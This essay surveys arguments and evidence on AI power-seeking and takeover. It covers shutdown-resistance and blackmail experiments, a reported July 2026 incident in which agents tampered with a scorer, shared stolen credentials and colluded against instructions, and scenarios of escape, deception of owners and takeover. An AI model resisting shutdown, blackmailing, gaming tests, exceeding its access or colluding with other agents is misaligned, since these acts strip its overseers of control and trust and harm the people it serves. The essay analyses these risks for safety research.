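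Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, replied that the instructions were ambiguous. They told the model to finish the problems and warned it about the shutdown, which could reasonably be read as putting the problems first. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions. Some still resisted, in up to 97 per cent of runs, though the rate depended heavily on the wording.

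On either interpretation, the models probably resisted in order to complete the task. The convergence premise predicts roughly this, since it treats survival as a means to other goals. The DeepMind result also shows that stating priorities clearly can remove the reason to resist, at least in an easy case.

The best-known blackmail experiment came from Anthropic the same year. Lynch and colleagues made each of 16 models the email assistant of an invented company. The model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The experimenters had designed the story so that blackmail was the obvious way to stop him. In one version, where the company's new plans also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. The models did not blackmail him when there was no threat of replacement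 and no conflict over goals.

Critics objected that the scenario left the models few other options and read like a story leading up to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said the situation was a test. This difference makes it harder to dismiss the result as play-acting, but the experiment is still little guide to how often an ordinary assistant would blackmail someone.

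The July agents gave up their own runs to help others, which neither experiment would lead us to expect. Some of their plans required an agent to risk wrecking its own test so that the rest could learn from the result. Organisers looked for agents with little time left and pressured them, and one organiser asked a volunteer whether it accepted "permadeath". An agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" after reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero.

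Part of this fits the theory well. Survival is only a means to a goal, so an agent that can no longer pass its test has little reason to continue. But like Omohundro's robot, an agent that cared only about passing its own test would have no reason to help the others, and many of these agents expressly wanted to. This should worry an owner who hopes agents will keep each other in check, because it suggests that they may cooperate even when they have nothing to gain.

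### Power beyond the task

There is now good evidence for the agency premise, in the sense relevant to the argument, because agents pursued goals in the wider world for days without anyone directing them. The convergence premise has empirical as well as theoretical support, because agents with small goals sought credentials, computing infrastructure and control over other systems as means to those goals. There is much less evidence for the extent premise, which requires agents that would keep seeking power until people had lost control.

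Before the July incident, METR had looked for such behaviour in agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, as part of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to complete the task or appear to complete it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR was not aware of any agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

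The July incident is more serious than anything in that summary, but it doesn't clearly contradict it. The agents gathered far more access than one test could justify, and they shared it with agents working on unrelated tasks. Even so, most of their stated reasons were ultimately about the scorer, and sceptics can fairly say that no agent on record has tried to rule anyone.

One agent's reasoning resembled the calculation that keeps the bounded paperclip system from gambling. The agent considered an extra way of tampering with the scorer before handing in its flag. It already expected to pass, and it estimated that the extra tampering would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its chances in more than 20 per cent. It dropped the plan for those reasons and showed no moral objection to tampering.

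METR's finding is reassuring about the agents that companies had in early 2026, but those agents usually had little reason to seek lasting power, because an agent that stops running when its task ends can't keep using what it gains. The July agents had partly overcome this limit by the time OpenAI noticed them. Many had left their notes, tools and stolen credentials on the message board, where agents that started later could pick them up.

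## Would superior intelligence be enough to take over?

OpenAI could still switch off every agent that broke into Hugging Face, but a takeover needs an AI system, or a group of them, that people can no longer stop. Bostrom thinks superior intelligence could make AI impossible for people to stop. *Superintelligence* compares our position to that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. A university reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, states the premise that argument needs, which is that a superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to take control of any resource on Earth, including people.

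*Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading group's summaries, lists the six abilities that Bostrom says would matter most: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. He counts an ability as a superpower only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. A system that could outwit any single security expert wouldn't have the hacking superpower if all the world's experts, with all their software, could still keep it out.

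In his scenario, researchers build a system that gets better at improving itself until it does most of the work of improving itself. Its intelligence then rises very quickly, and it acquires any of the six abilities it still lacks. It behaves well while it prepares a plan, escaping from its developers if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start so that nobody can resist.

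The computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily bring power. Bostrom says a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligent computer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no control over us.

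Human history partly supports Davis. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do and far less power, because they had not yet built up thousands of years of shared knowledge. But this gives little reassurance about AI, because a new model starts with much of what people have written down, and one copy can pass whatever it works out to thousands of others.

### How large a lead would it need?

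Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow complete world domination. Readers tested this idea against history in the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). One cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spanish were also helped by disease, took their opponents' leaders hostage, and attracted many local rebels who wrongly expected to benefit from the victory.

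Kokotajlo answered that an AI system would have local help too. A takeover might look like a world war between human alliances, in which the system advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. That is more plausible than a war between robots and a united humanity, since people have rarely united against anything, but it requires one side to trust the system with its strategy.

The reader who cited Cortés and Pizarro also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by dropping its few atomic bombs on Soviet cities. A sceptic pointed out that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a huge part of its territory and most of its manufacturing. A government with equal chances of dominating the world and being destroyed would probably not take the gamble anyway. But a system that wants as many paperclips as possible might take it, for the reasons given earlier with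 the threshold formula.

Christiano, who took part in the discussion, thought a lead of this size would be hard to get by growth alone. A project with a $1 billion budget that became 10,000 times as productive would have the output of a $10 trillion economy, still a modest fraction of the world's. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. It could try to steal the rest, but he thought governments were more likely to confiscate the assets of a dominant AI company than to lose their own to it. Another participant objected that controlling the right small part of the economy, such as the major armies, might be enough for a takeover. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could be decisive, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

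### Would self-improvement provide the lead?

Whether self-improvement produces such a jump depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose a system needs 12 months to design a successor that does research twice as fast. If the next improvement is no harder, it takes six months, the one after that takes three, and any number of improvements at this rate would fit into two years. If each improvement is twice as hard as the last, each takes 12 months, and progress is fast but steady. If each is three times as hard as the last, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

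KatjaGrace asked why investing intelligence in intelligence should cause an explosion, when investing money to make more money produces steady growth. One answer was that nobody has yet invested in redesigning the mind that does the investing. Modern economic growth also feels steady to us but would look explosive to anyone from a premodern society.

Sceptics, including Thorstad, doubt that AI self-improvement would become a runaway process. An essay in Persuasion argues that virtually all real processes settle into a steady state where no further improvement is possible. It adds that computers have translated instructions into better programs for decades, so an AI system that writes code is the latest step in a long development. The point about limits is probably right, but a limit far above human ability would not protect us. Chess programs must have a limit too, and it is well above the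 level of the best human player.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give a better reason for doubt in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They point to evidence that a system's performance depends in a regular way on data and computing power. If a given amount of hardware can only do so much, a system can't improve without limit by rewriting its own code. To keep improving, it would have to obtain more chips, which would usually belong to someone else.

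The evidence from 2026 fits the middle case better than the explosive one. In September Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It has found no sustained doubling of its own pace. These findings are consistent, because even if Claude finished a quarter of the work instantly, the other three quarters would take as long as before, and the whole would go only a third faster. But the present pace is weak evidence about the future, because a system that did 90 per cent of the work instantly would make the whole ten times as fast.

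### An adviser or a chief executive?

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will become far better than people at software, hacking and much of science. Their main argument would still hold, because people will own AI systems too, so the contest that matters is between AI and people aided by AI.

They divide AI systems by the horizon of their goals. They count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and choosing shares to hold for a week as short-horizon goals, because somebody can judge the result on its own merits. Long-horizon goals include running a company for a decade and taking over the world, which might involve setting up companies, winning elections in several countries and building secret laboratories. Nobody can judge such a strategy with confidence until it is complete.

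Loss of control then requires that powerful AI with long-horizon goals exists, which Barak and Edelman grant for the sake of argument, and that in several key fields no AI without such goals is comparably powerful. If short-horizon systems are nearly as good, people can use them to defend themselves, and the long-horizon system has no decisive lead.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. In the first firm, an AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human can follow the reasoning and check whether the share rises. An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it found strategies that no such explanation could justify. They compare these strategies to a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of possible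 replies, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly for years.

Barak and Edelman doubt that a superintelligence's long-term strategies would work outside games, because the real world is too chaotic. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over days, but their advantage shrinks the further ahead they forecast. Barak and Edelman expect the same of economies and wars, where they think a superintelligence forecasting far enough ahead would do no better than a rule of thumb.

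They also give reasons to expect most powerful systems to have short horizons. Training by trial and error becomes very inefficient when the reward comes only at the end of a long task. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, fewer than one attempt in 150 gets through 100 steps. And there is no obvious reason why a system trained on short tasks would acquire long-term goals. They imagine an AI that writes code and also writes the tests for its future work. It could write one faulty test, accepting a low score on that task to collect easy rewards on later ones. But they expect it not to do this, because it learned to maximise its reward on each task separately.

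The July agents make that last prediction less certain, because some of them risked failing their own tests so that others could learn from the result. But they pursued the group's interest for days rather than years, which falls far short of planning a conquest.

### Are leaders the cleverest people?

Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. They argue that if raw cognitive skill were the key to long-range decisions, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and about one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above average.

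| Occupation | Cognitive score, in standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors score higher on intelligence tests than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI would have a much greater advantage over humans as an engineer than as a chief executive.

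The figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because leaders need many qualities. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on nine unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence. Someone three standard deviations above average overall would then, on average, be only one above average in intelligence, even though every extra point of intelligence helped. In the Swedish data, the heads of large companies do score higher than the heads of small ones. The data also include nobody 20 standard deviations above average, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if a machine scored that high.

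The argument from chaos has a similar gap. An agent that can't predict the next decade can still prepare for it by gathering resources that help in almost any future, such as money and computing power under the convergence premise. The conquistadors succeeded without a 20-year plan. A system could also take over through a series of short-horizon steps, checking each before starting the next. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at short-horizon skills, including hacking.

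The remaining part of the argument concerns people who have short-horizon AI of their own, and it is harder to answer. Critics reply that a chief executive who always takes the AI's advice, because rivals who take it do better, does little more than approve the AI's decisions. But a human who keeps the authority to refuse can stop a strategy when it starts to look like a coup, as long as the danger shows up in something the human is measuring.

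### What could the systems of 2026 do?

Barak and Edelman wrote when language models could barely keep track of a long conversation. METR now measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In May it put the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the longest its tests can reliably measure. Recent estimates suggest that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate 16 hours would become 2,000, about a working year, in a little over two years, though nobody knows whether the trend will last. The tasks are also mostly of the kind that Barak and Edelman expected AI to master, with a result that somebody can check, so completing 16 hours of programming is poor evidence that a model could run a country.

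Barak, who now works on alignment at OpenAI as well as teaching at Harvard, has changed his emphasis. In January 2025, in his blog essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), he predicted that AI would reach general human-level ability within two to four years. He also argued that humanity could survive a superintelligence with bad goals, starting with the example of Kim Jong Un, a badly misaligned person with more than 50 nuclear bombs. In March 2026 he reported that capabilities were still improving exponentially (Windows on Theory, 2026).

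By July, Barak was saying that AI can clearly conceive and carry out long-term plans. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with a chain of reasoning that ran to 125 pages even in summary. This doesn't refute his earlier point about prediction, because a mathematical argument is far less chaotic than a war, but he no longer relies much on that point. He says a gradual loss of control through a series of less and less trustworthy models is less likely than he might once have thought, though nobody can fully rule it out yet.

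Barak is now reassured mainly by how models fail. In the pattern he calls bounded misalignment, a model asked to do one thing may cheat at it or pursue it too eagerly, but doesn't pretend to do it while secretly pursuing something unrelated. If he is right, developers can have one model monitor another, and can even use a stronger model as the monitor, without fearing that the two will conspire. Barak published this on 13 July, before the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' misconduct in that attack was closely related to their tasks, which supports his view. But hundreds of agents with separate tasks also joined in a common plan against their instructions, which does not.

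Barak expects that, in the long run, AI will help defenders more than hackers. Software is insecure partly because companies would rather pay programmers to add features than to find bugs, and because hospitals and town halls can't afford staff to install every update. Cheap AI programmers would ease both problems, although attackers may adopt the technology first. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured AI models' growing ability to attack. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

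Barak and Edelman were most sceptical about manipulation. They observed that intelligence is little help in persuading a dog to give up a bone. Their readers pointed out that it helps somewhat, since a person can offer the dog something better. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a larger advantage than the dog example suggests. But giving money to a charity is a small and respectable act, so success at raising donations is little evidence of whether a system could talk a soldier into disobeying orders.

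Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that context limits how persuasive even a very clever speaker can be. Hitler rose to power by appealing to a humiliation Germans already felt, and nobody could have persuaded them that only paperclips mattered. But the paperclip system wouldn't need to persuade anyone of that. It could pay people to supply wire, and they would have no reason to ask what it was for.

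None of this yet amounts to Bostrom's superpowers, and the International AI Safety Report likewise judged the relevant abilities still too weak for a loss of control. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents concerns only the internet, not the whole world. Losing the internet would be a catastrophe for banks and hospitals, but it would leave armies, farms and much machinery that isn't connected to it, as well as people with good reason to fight back.

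### Does a conqueror have to be good at everything?

In one sceptical argument, the risk depends on which AI developers build first: a system that is safe in the limited sense that it doesn't want to kill or enslave humanity, or one that is able to do so. Believers emphasise that only a small share of the goals a mind could have are safe in this sense. Sceptics reply that the ability to take over is also rare, since none of the 8 billion general intelligences already on Earth could conquer the rest. They add that a system that tries to take over before it is able to will fail, which will show people what methods to guard against and persuade them to spend more on safety.

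Sceptics think the second target is small because a conqueror would have to do many difficult things, most of them for the first time. Training removes the faults that affect a system's ordinary work but leaves the others in place, much as Bobby Fischer could believe conspiracy theories without playing worse chess. Some steps may also be impossible to work out in advance. Physicists can't solve the exact equations for more than a few atoms, so they use approximations and check them with experiments. A system developing a new weapon would have to run experiments too, which would take time and give people a chance to notice.

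If a plan has five such steps and the system has an 80 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all five about a third of the time. At those odds, the bounded paperclip system would keep doing its job, because it needed about a 99 per cent chance of success to attempt a takeover. The system that wanted unlimited clips would make the attempt unless waiting improved its chances.

Nintil accepts most of these limits but still finds plenty of risk. It assumes that AI can't improve itself much, invent miraculous technology or persuade people better than the best human swindler. That still leaves a system with a near-perfect memory that plans well and thinks perhaps 100 times as fast as a person. Nintil compares it to a company the size of Google whose employees share their thoughts instantly, never leave and never hold a meeting. Such a system would need only the right mixture of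 abilities, just as an army can win without being better in every respect. It could build or hire specialist programs to make up for its weaknesses.

Large numbers of AIs might also make up for a lack of superior intelligence. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky considers AI that is no cleverer than a skilled person working from home. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the hardware used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware. He says we would be right to worry if that many talented people on another planet were trying to overthrow us over the internet.

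These replies show that a conqueror need not be good at everything, but not that it would avoid an early mistake, and the argument from two targets depends on that. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people who have put up with a government for years rise against it within days once they see they could win. The warnings may also be easy to misread. After a failed attempt, people know to watch for the method it used, but the next system can learn about that failure from the news.

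### Electricity, chips and technicians

AI systems run on machines that people maintain. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that an AI system at war with us would stop if somebody cut the power, the cooling or the network, and that a true superintelligence would realise this. Destroying humanity would destroy the power stations and chip factories the AI system relied on.

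An AI system's size makes it easier to find. GPT-3, a small model by present standards, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory to load, far more than a home computer has. Nintil concludes that an escaped system could only copy itself usefully to large data centres, which belong to a few companies with good security. Its reviewers replied that a model can run across several sites with a modest loss of speed, and that developers keep finding ways to make models smaller. A system also might not need to escape. Karnofsky describes one that takes over its owner's servers and sends back convincing reports of profitable work.

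According to Nintil, an AI system without exotic technology would need either human helpers or a large number of robots. The system might find helpers fairly easily. In one scenario, it sets up a robotics company online, poses as a reclusive engineer with an inheritance, and hires an assistant to attend meetings in person. The employees believe they are simply working for an ambitious firm.

An AI system's dependence on people is a good argument that it wouldn't exterminate us soon, but a much weaker argument against a takeover, which requires only lasting control. Kings depended on farmers for food, and this seldom gave the farmers control of the kingdom. Similarly, a system that controlled the payroll, the police and the news could have technicians maintain its cooling system indefinitely. But it would be easier to stop than a king, because a few well-placed people could cut its power.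 Until it had secured its own supply, it would have to win their cooperation or keep them from learning what it was doing.

### Many systems instead of one

Bostrom's scenario has one system far ahead of everything else. If several companies have systems of similar strength, each system faces opponents that can think as fast as it can, and none of them could gain the near-absolute power Tarsney describes. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would also have strong reasons to oppose each other, because each would want all the steel for its own product.

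Competition gives an AI system a reason to attempt a takeover early. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of success today and would have a 50 per cent chance next year. Without competition, it should wait. But if there is a 90 per cent chance that a stronger rival or a replacement arrives first and makes a takeover impossible, waiting gives it only a 5 per cent chance of success, so it does better to try now. Competition should therefore produce more attempts, made earlier and with worse odds. These would give humanity the warnings sceptics hope for, though the failed attempts may do damage.

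Omohundro, who introduced the argument about power-seeking with his chess robot example, proposed using this rivalry to keep the peace. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, transcribed by a reader of KatjaGrace's post, he said that people will probably be unable to monitor machines that think much faster than they do, but that AI systems could monitor one another. He suggested a large community of people and AI systems under a kind of constitution, in which every member has an interest in stopping anyone who breaks it. Barak makes a similar proposal, which is to ensure that people with good intentions hold most of the computing power, and to spend a fixed share of it on safety.

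Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among AI systems would help if they had more in common with each other than with us. The combined strength of all the AI systems would then matter against the strength of humanity, and the systems we relied on for defence would be against us. His argument assumes that the systems would coordinate, which is more plausible for some than for others. Copies of one model have the same training and probably similar goals, so they may cooperate as readily as the July agents did. Models from competing companies have less in common, and each could gain by reporting the others to its owner. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show whether competing companies' models would cooperate, because the agents all ran on OpenAI's models.

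## How should a long chain of uncertain premises be weighed?

Sceptics also object to how believers combine the premises. Even if each of four premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 24 per cent. Sceptics add that believers often show that a step is possible and then treat it as probable.

Carlsmith shares some of this unease. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he admits that his account feels like "a very specific way things could go" and that he expects such visions of the future to be generally wrong. He still assigned a probability to each step so that people who disagreed with him could identify which steps they disputed.

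### Carlsmith's six numbers

His argument is about AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power over people would involve, and outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. All six steps have to happen by 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
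|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
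| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of a takeover is 5.4 per cent, which leaves out the last step because that step is a value judgement. He rounded the total for all six steps to 5 per cent and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit them. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent but gave no new numbers for the separate steps.

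He put the chance that safe systems would be hard to build at only 40 per cent because he was torn. Developers choose systems by how they behave and don't directly control the systems' goals. But training hard against visible attempts to gain power might work well, and 50 years was a long time to make progress. He expected smaller accidents to make people more careful before one caused a trillion dollars of damage. Even that much damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be far less serious than the disempowerment of everybody.

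Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the overall probability. The effect of raising one depends on how close it already is to 100 per cent. If the incentives were certain, the overall probability would rise only to 6.4 per cent. It would rise to 12.8 per cent if it were certain that safe systems are much harder to build, and certainty that the damage would grow into a complete loss of power would, alone, have the same effect.

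In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, about the same steps. The last column below gives what Carlsmith's total would be if he used their answer for that step and kept his own for the others.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total with their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
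| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that people would build such systems and struggle to make them safe, but far more hopeful about what would happen next. They saw only a 5 per cent chance that humanity would permanently lose control, even if AI systems had already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. This estimate, the most disputed of the six, concerns the extent and success premises.

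Multiplying the superforecasters' six answers gives 0.2 per cent, but they estimated the whole argument at 1 per cent. Such a gap can arise when some members of a group are consistently pessimistic and others consistently optimistic. If one forecaster gives 90 per cent to each of two steps and another gives 10 per cent to each, their results for the two steps together are 81 and 1 per cent, which average 41 per cent. Averaging each step first gives 50 per cent for both, and multiplying those averages gives 25 per cent.

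Carlsmith's own total is not very stable either. It ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for all the steps. If the six steps were equally likely, raising the probability of each from 46 to 86 per cent would be enough to move the total across that whole range. Few people can say with confidence which of those two probabilities better describes their view of AI in 2070.

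Companies now build and sell agents that plan, and AI has out-persuaded champion debaters, so a reader in late 2026 might treat the first two premises as settled. That would raise Carlsmith's total to about 10 per cent, but the probabilities of the later premises should change too. If the systems have arrived this early, developers have had much less than 50 years to learn how to make them safe. On the other hand, the July attack gave people the kind of early warning Carlsmith hoped for, and did far less than a trillion dollars of damage.

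### When one step makes the next more likely

Believers reply to the sceptic that the steps aren't independent. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is very hard to control. If it is, each of three steps towards a takeover has a 90 per cent chance. If it isn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. But the chance of all three happening is about 36 per cent, because once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control and the other two are likely to follow.

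This is a good reply to anyone who estimates each step's probability without considering the earlier steps and then multiplies the results. It doesn't apply to Carlsmith's calculation, because he estimates each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps hold, and multiplying such probabilities is correct however closely the steps depend on each other. Thorstad leaves out that assumption when he restates the six steps. This does no harm in his paper, which doesn't multiply them, but a reader who assigned probabilities to his version could easily forget to take the earlier steps into account.

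Carlsmith warns that people may still fail to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough. To judge whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a takeover, a forecaster has to picture a world where powerful AI systems exist, safe ones are hard to build, and companies have released dangerous ones anyway. A forecaster who pictures today's world plus one bad accident will give too low a number. The superforecasters may have done this when they answered 5 per cent, though they may also have had good reasons to expect the world to respond effectively.

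One step can also make the next less likely. Carlsmith's example is nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after several high-profile accidents. An AI accident that caused a trillion dollars of damage could similarly frighten governments into banning the systems responsible. So the fact that the steps are connected doesn't show that the overall probability should be higher.

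### Splitting and merging

Yudkowsky has called a related mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Many people are reluctant to give a probability above 90 per cent to anything uncertain. At 90 per cent each, ten steps have a 35 per cent chance of all happening, and 20 have a 12 per cent chance. Dividing a delivery of wire to the paperclip factory into 20 steps, starting with the supplier opening the email, would therefore give it a 12 per cent chance of arriving, even though most deliveries arrive.

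Multiplying probabilities can also make safety look unlikely. To prevent a takeover, people might have to notice the danger, agree on what to do, act in time and keep their safeguards working for decades. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 41 per cent.

Carlsmith tested for this problem by reducing his argument to three steps. He gave a 65 per cent chance that the systems would be feasible, 35 per cent that safe ones would be much harder to build, and 20 per cent that unsafe ones would disempower people on a catastrophic scale. Multiplied together, these give 4.6 per cent, close to his original answer. However, he deliberately made the two sets of numbers consistent, so the match is weak evidence that his original six were free of the bias. He adds that merging steps may lead a forecaster to overlook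 how many separate things have to happen.

The objection to splitting an argument into steps is sound when the extra steps are nearly certain, or when a forecaster would hesitate to give anything a high probability, but not when every step is necessary and in real doubt. Someone can believe that AI systems will seek great power and that people will stop them, so those two questions need separate answers.

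### Several routes to the same end

Carlsmith regards his total as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. Soares objects more broadly that Carlsmith presents the risk as a list of things that must all go wrong, when it may be more natural to list many things that could each go wrong.

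The probability of a takeover story can depend heavily on whether its steps are all required or are alternatives to each other. Carlsmith describes four ways an AI system might get people to work for it: paying them, making promises, persuading them and threatening them. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The system then has a 6 per cent chance of getting the labour if it needs all four to work, and a 94 per cent chance if any one is enough. A sceptic who treats every detail of a takeover story as a requirement is often making a mistake, because a capable system could replace most of the details with something else.

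But extra routes to a takeover don't make a condition that every route shares more likely to be met. However the system finds its workers, it has to seek more power than people would let it keep and overcome anyone who tries to stop it. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that any system will seek that much power, the chance of a takeover can't exceed 10 per cent, even with a thousand ways to carry one out.

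Repeated opportunities raise the total risk, as extra routes do. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report complained that Carlsmith asks whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe, not whether it will reach lasting safety. If the danger never goes away, a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year becomes about 36 per cent over 45 years. That calculation treats each year as independent, though. Twenty years with very capable AI systems and no catastrophe would be some evidence that the yearly risk was lower than 1 per cent, or that people had learned to manage it.

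### Chance and ignorance

All of these calculations assume that a single probability can sensibly describe the risk. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that it often can't, because it mixes randomness with ignorance. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides nobody has seen. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star with a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. As many as four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to name a single probability, you might guess 1/3 from the sides you can see.

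Lohn applies this to an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent. The expert might have strong evidence on both sides, with 25 per cent of it pointing to catastrophe and 75 per cent pointing away. Or the expert might be 99.6 per cent ignorant, with 0.1 per cent pointing to catastrophe and 0.3 per cent pointing away. The expert would answer "25 per cent" in both cases, but in the second would have almost no evidence either way.

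This makes the sceptic's complaint about possibility more exact. If believers have found nothing that rules out a takeover but have no evidence for one, they have shown only that it has high Plausibility. Sceptics make the opposite mistake if they treat a lack of evidence for a takeover as evidence against one. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side. A government still has to decide how much to spend on safeguards, and to do that it must give some weight to the unknown sides of the die.

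### What forecasters disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to find out why informed people's estimates of AI risk differ so much. As Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024) report in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, FRI recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting.

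At the start, the typical sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1 per cent, and the typical worried participant put it at 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Of the six worried participants whose estimates fell, three said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The work later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

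Despite these differing numbers, the two groups gave similar answers to some other questions. The sceptics thought there was a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95 per cent of economically important mental work, and the worried group thought there was an 88 per cent chance. Both groups also thought there was a substantial chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

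Jhrosenberg and colleagues traced the gap to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for very advanced AI, and how well society will respond. The second question is about the extent premise, and the other three are mostly about the success premise.

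A disagreement about method underlay these questions. The worried participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. The two groups also started from different observations. The sceptics began with the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group with the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

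The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. One of the most useful tests both sides could agree on was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the nearly 23-point gap between them. The July attack is the kind of evidence the sceptics asked for, although it involved no lethal technology and OpenAI could still shut the agents down.

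These numbers are estimates of extinction or lasting collapse, not takeover. FRI counted a catastrophe only if humanity died out or if, for at least a million years, its population stayed below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI system that seized permanent control but kept eight billion people well fed wouldn't count. Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the July attack, put his own probability of extinction at perhaps a fifth of his probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI.

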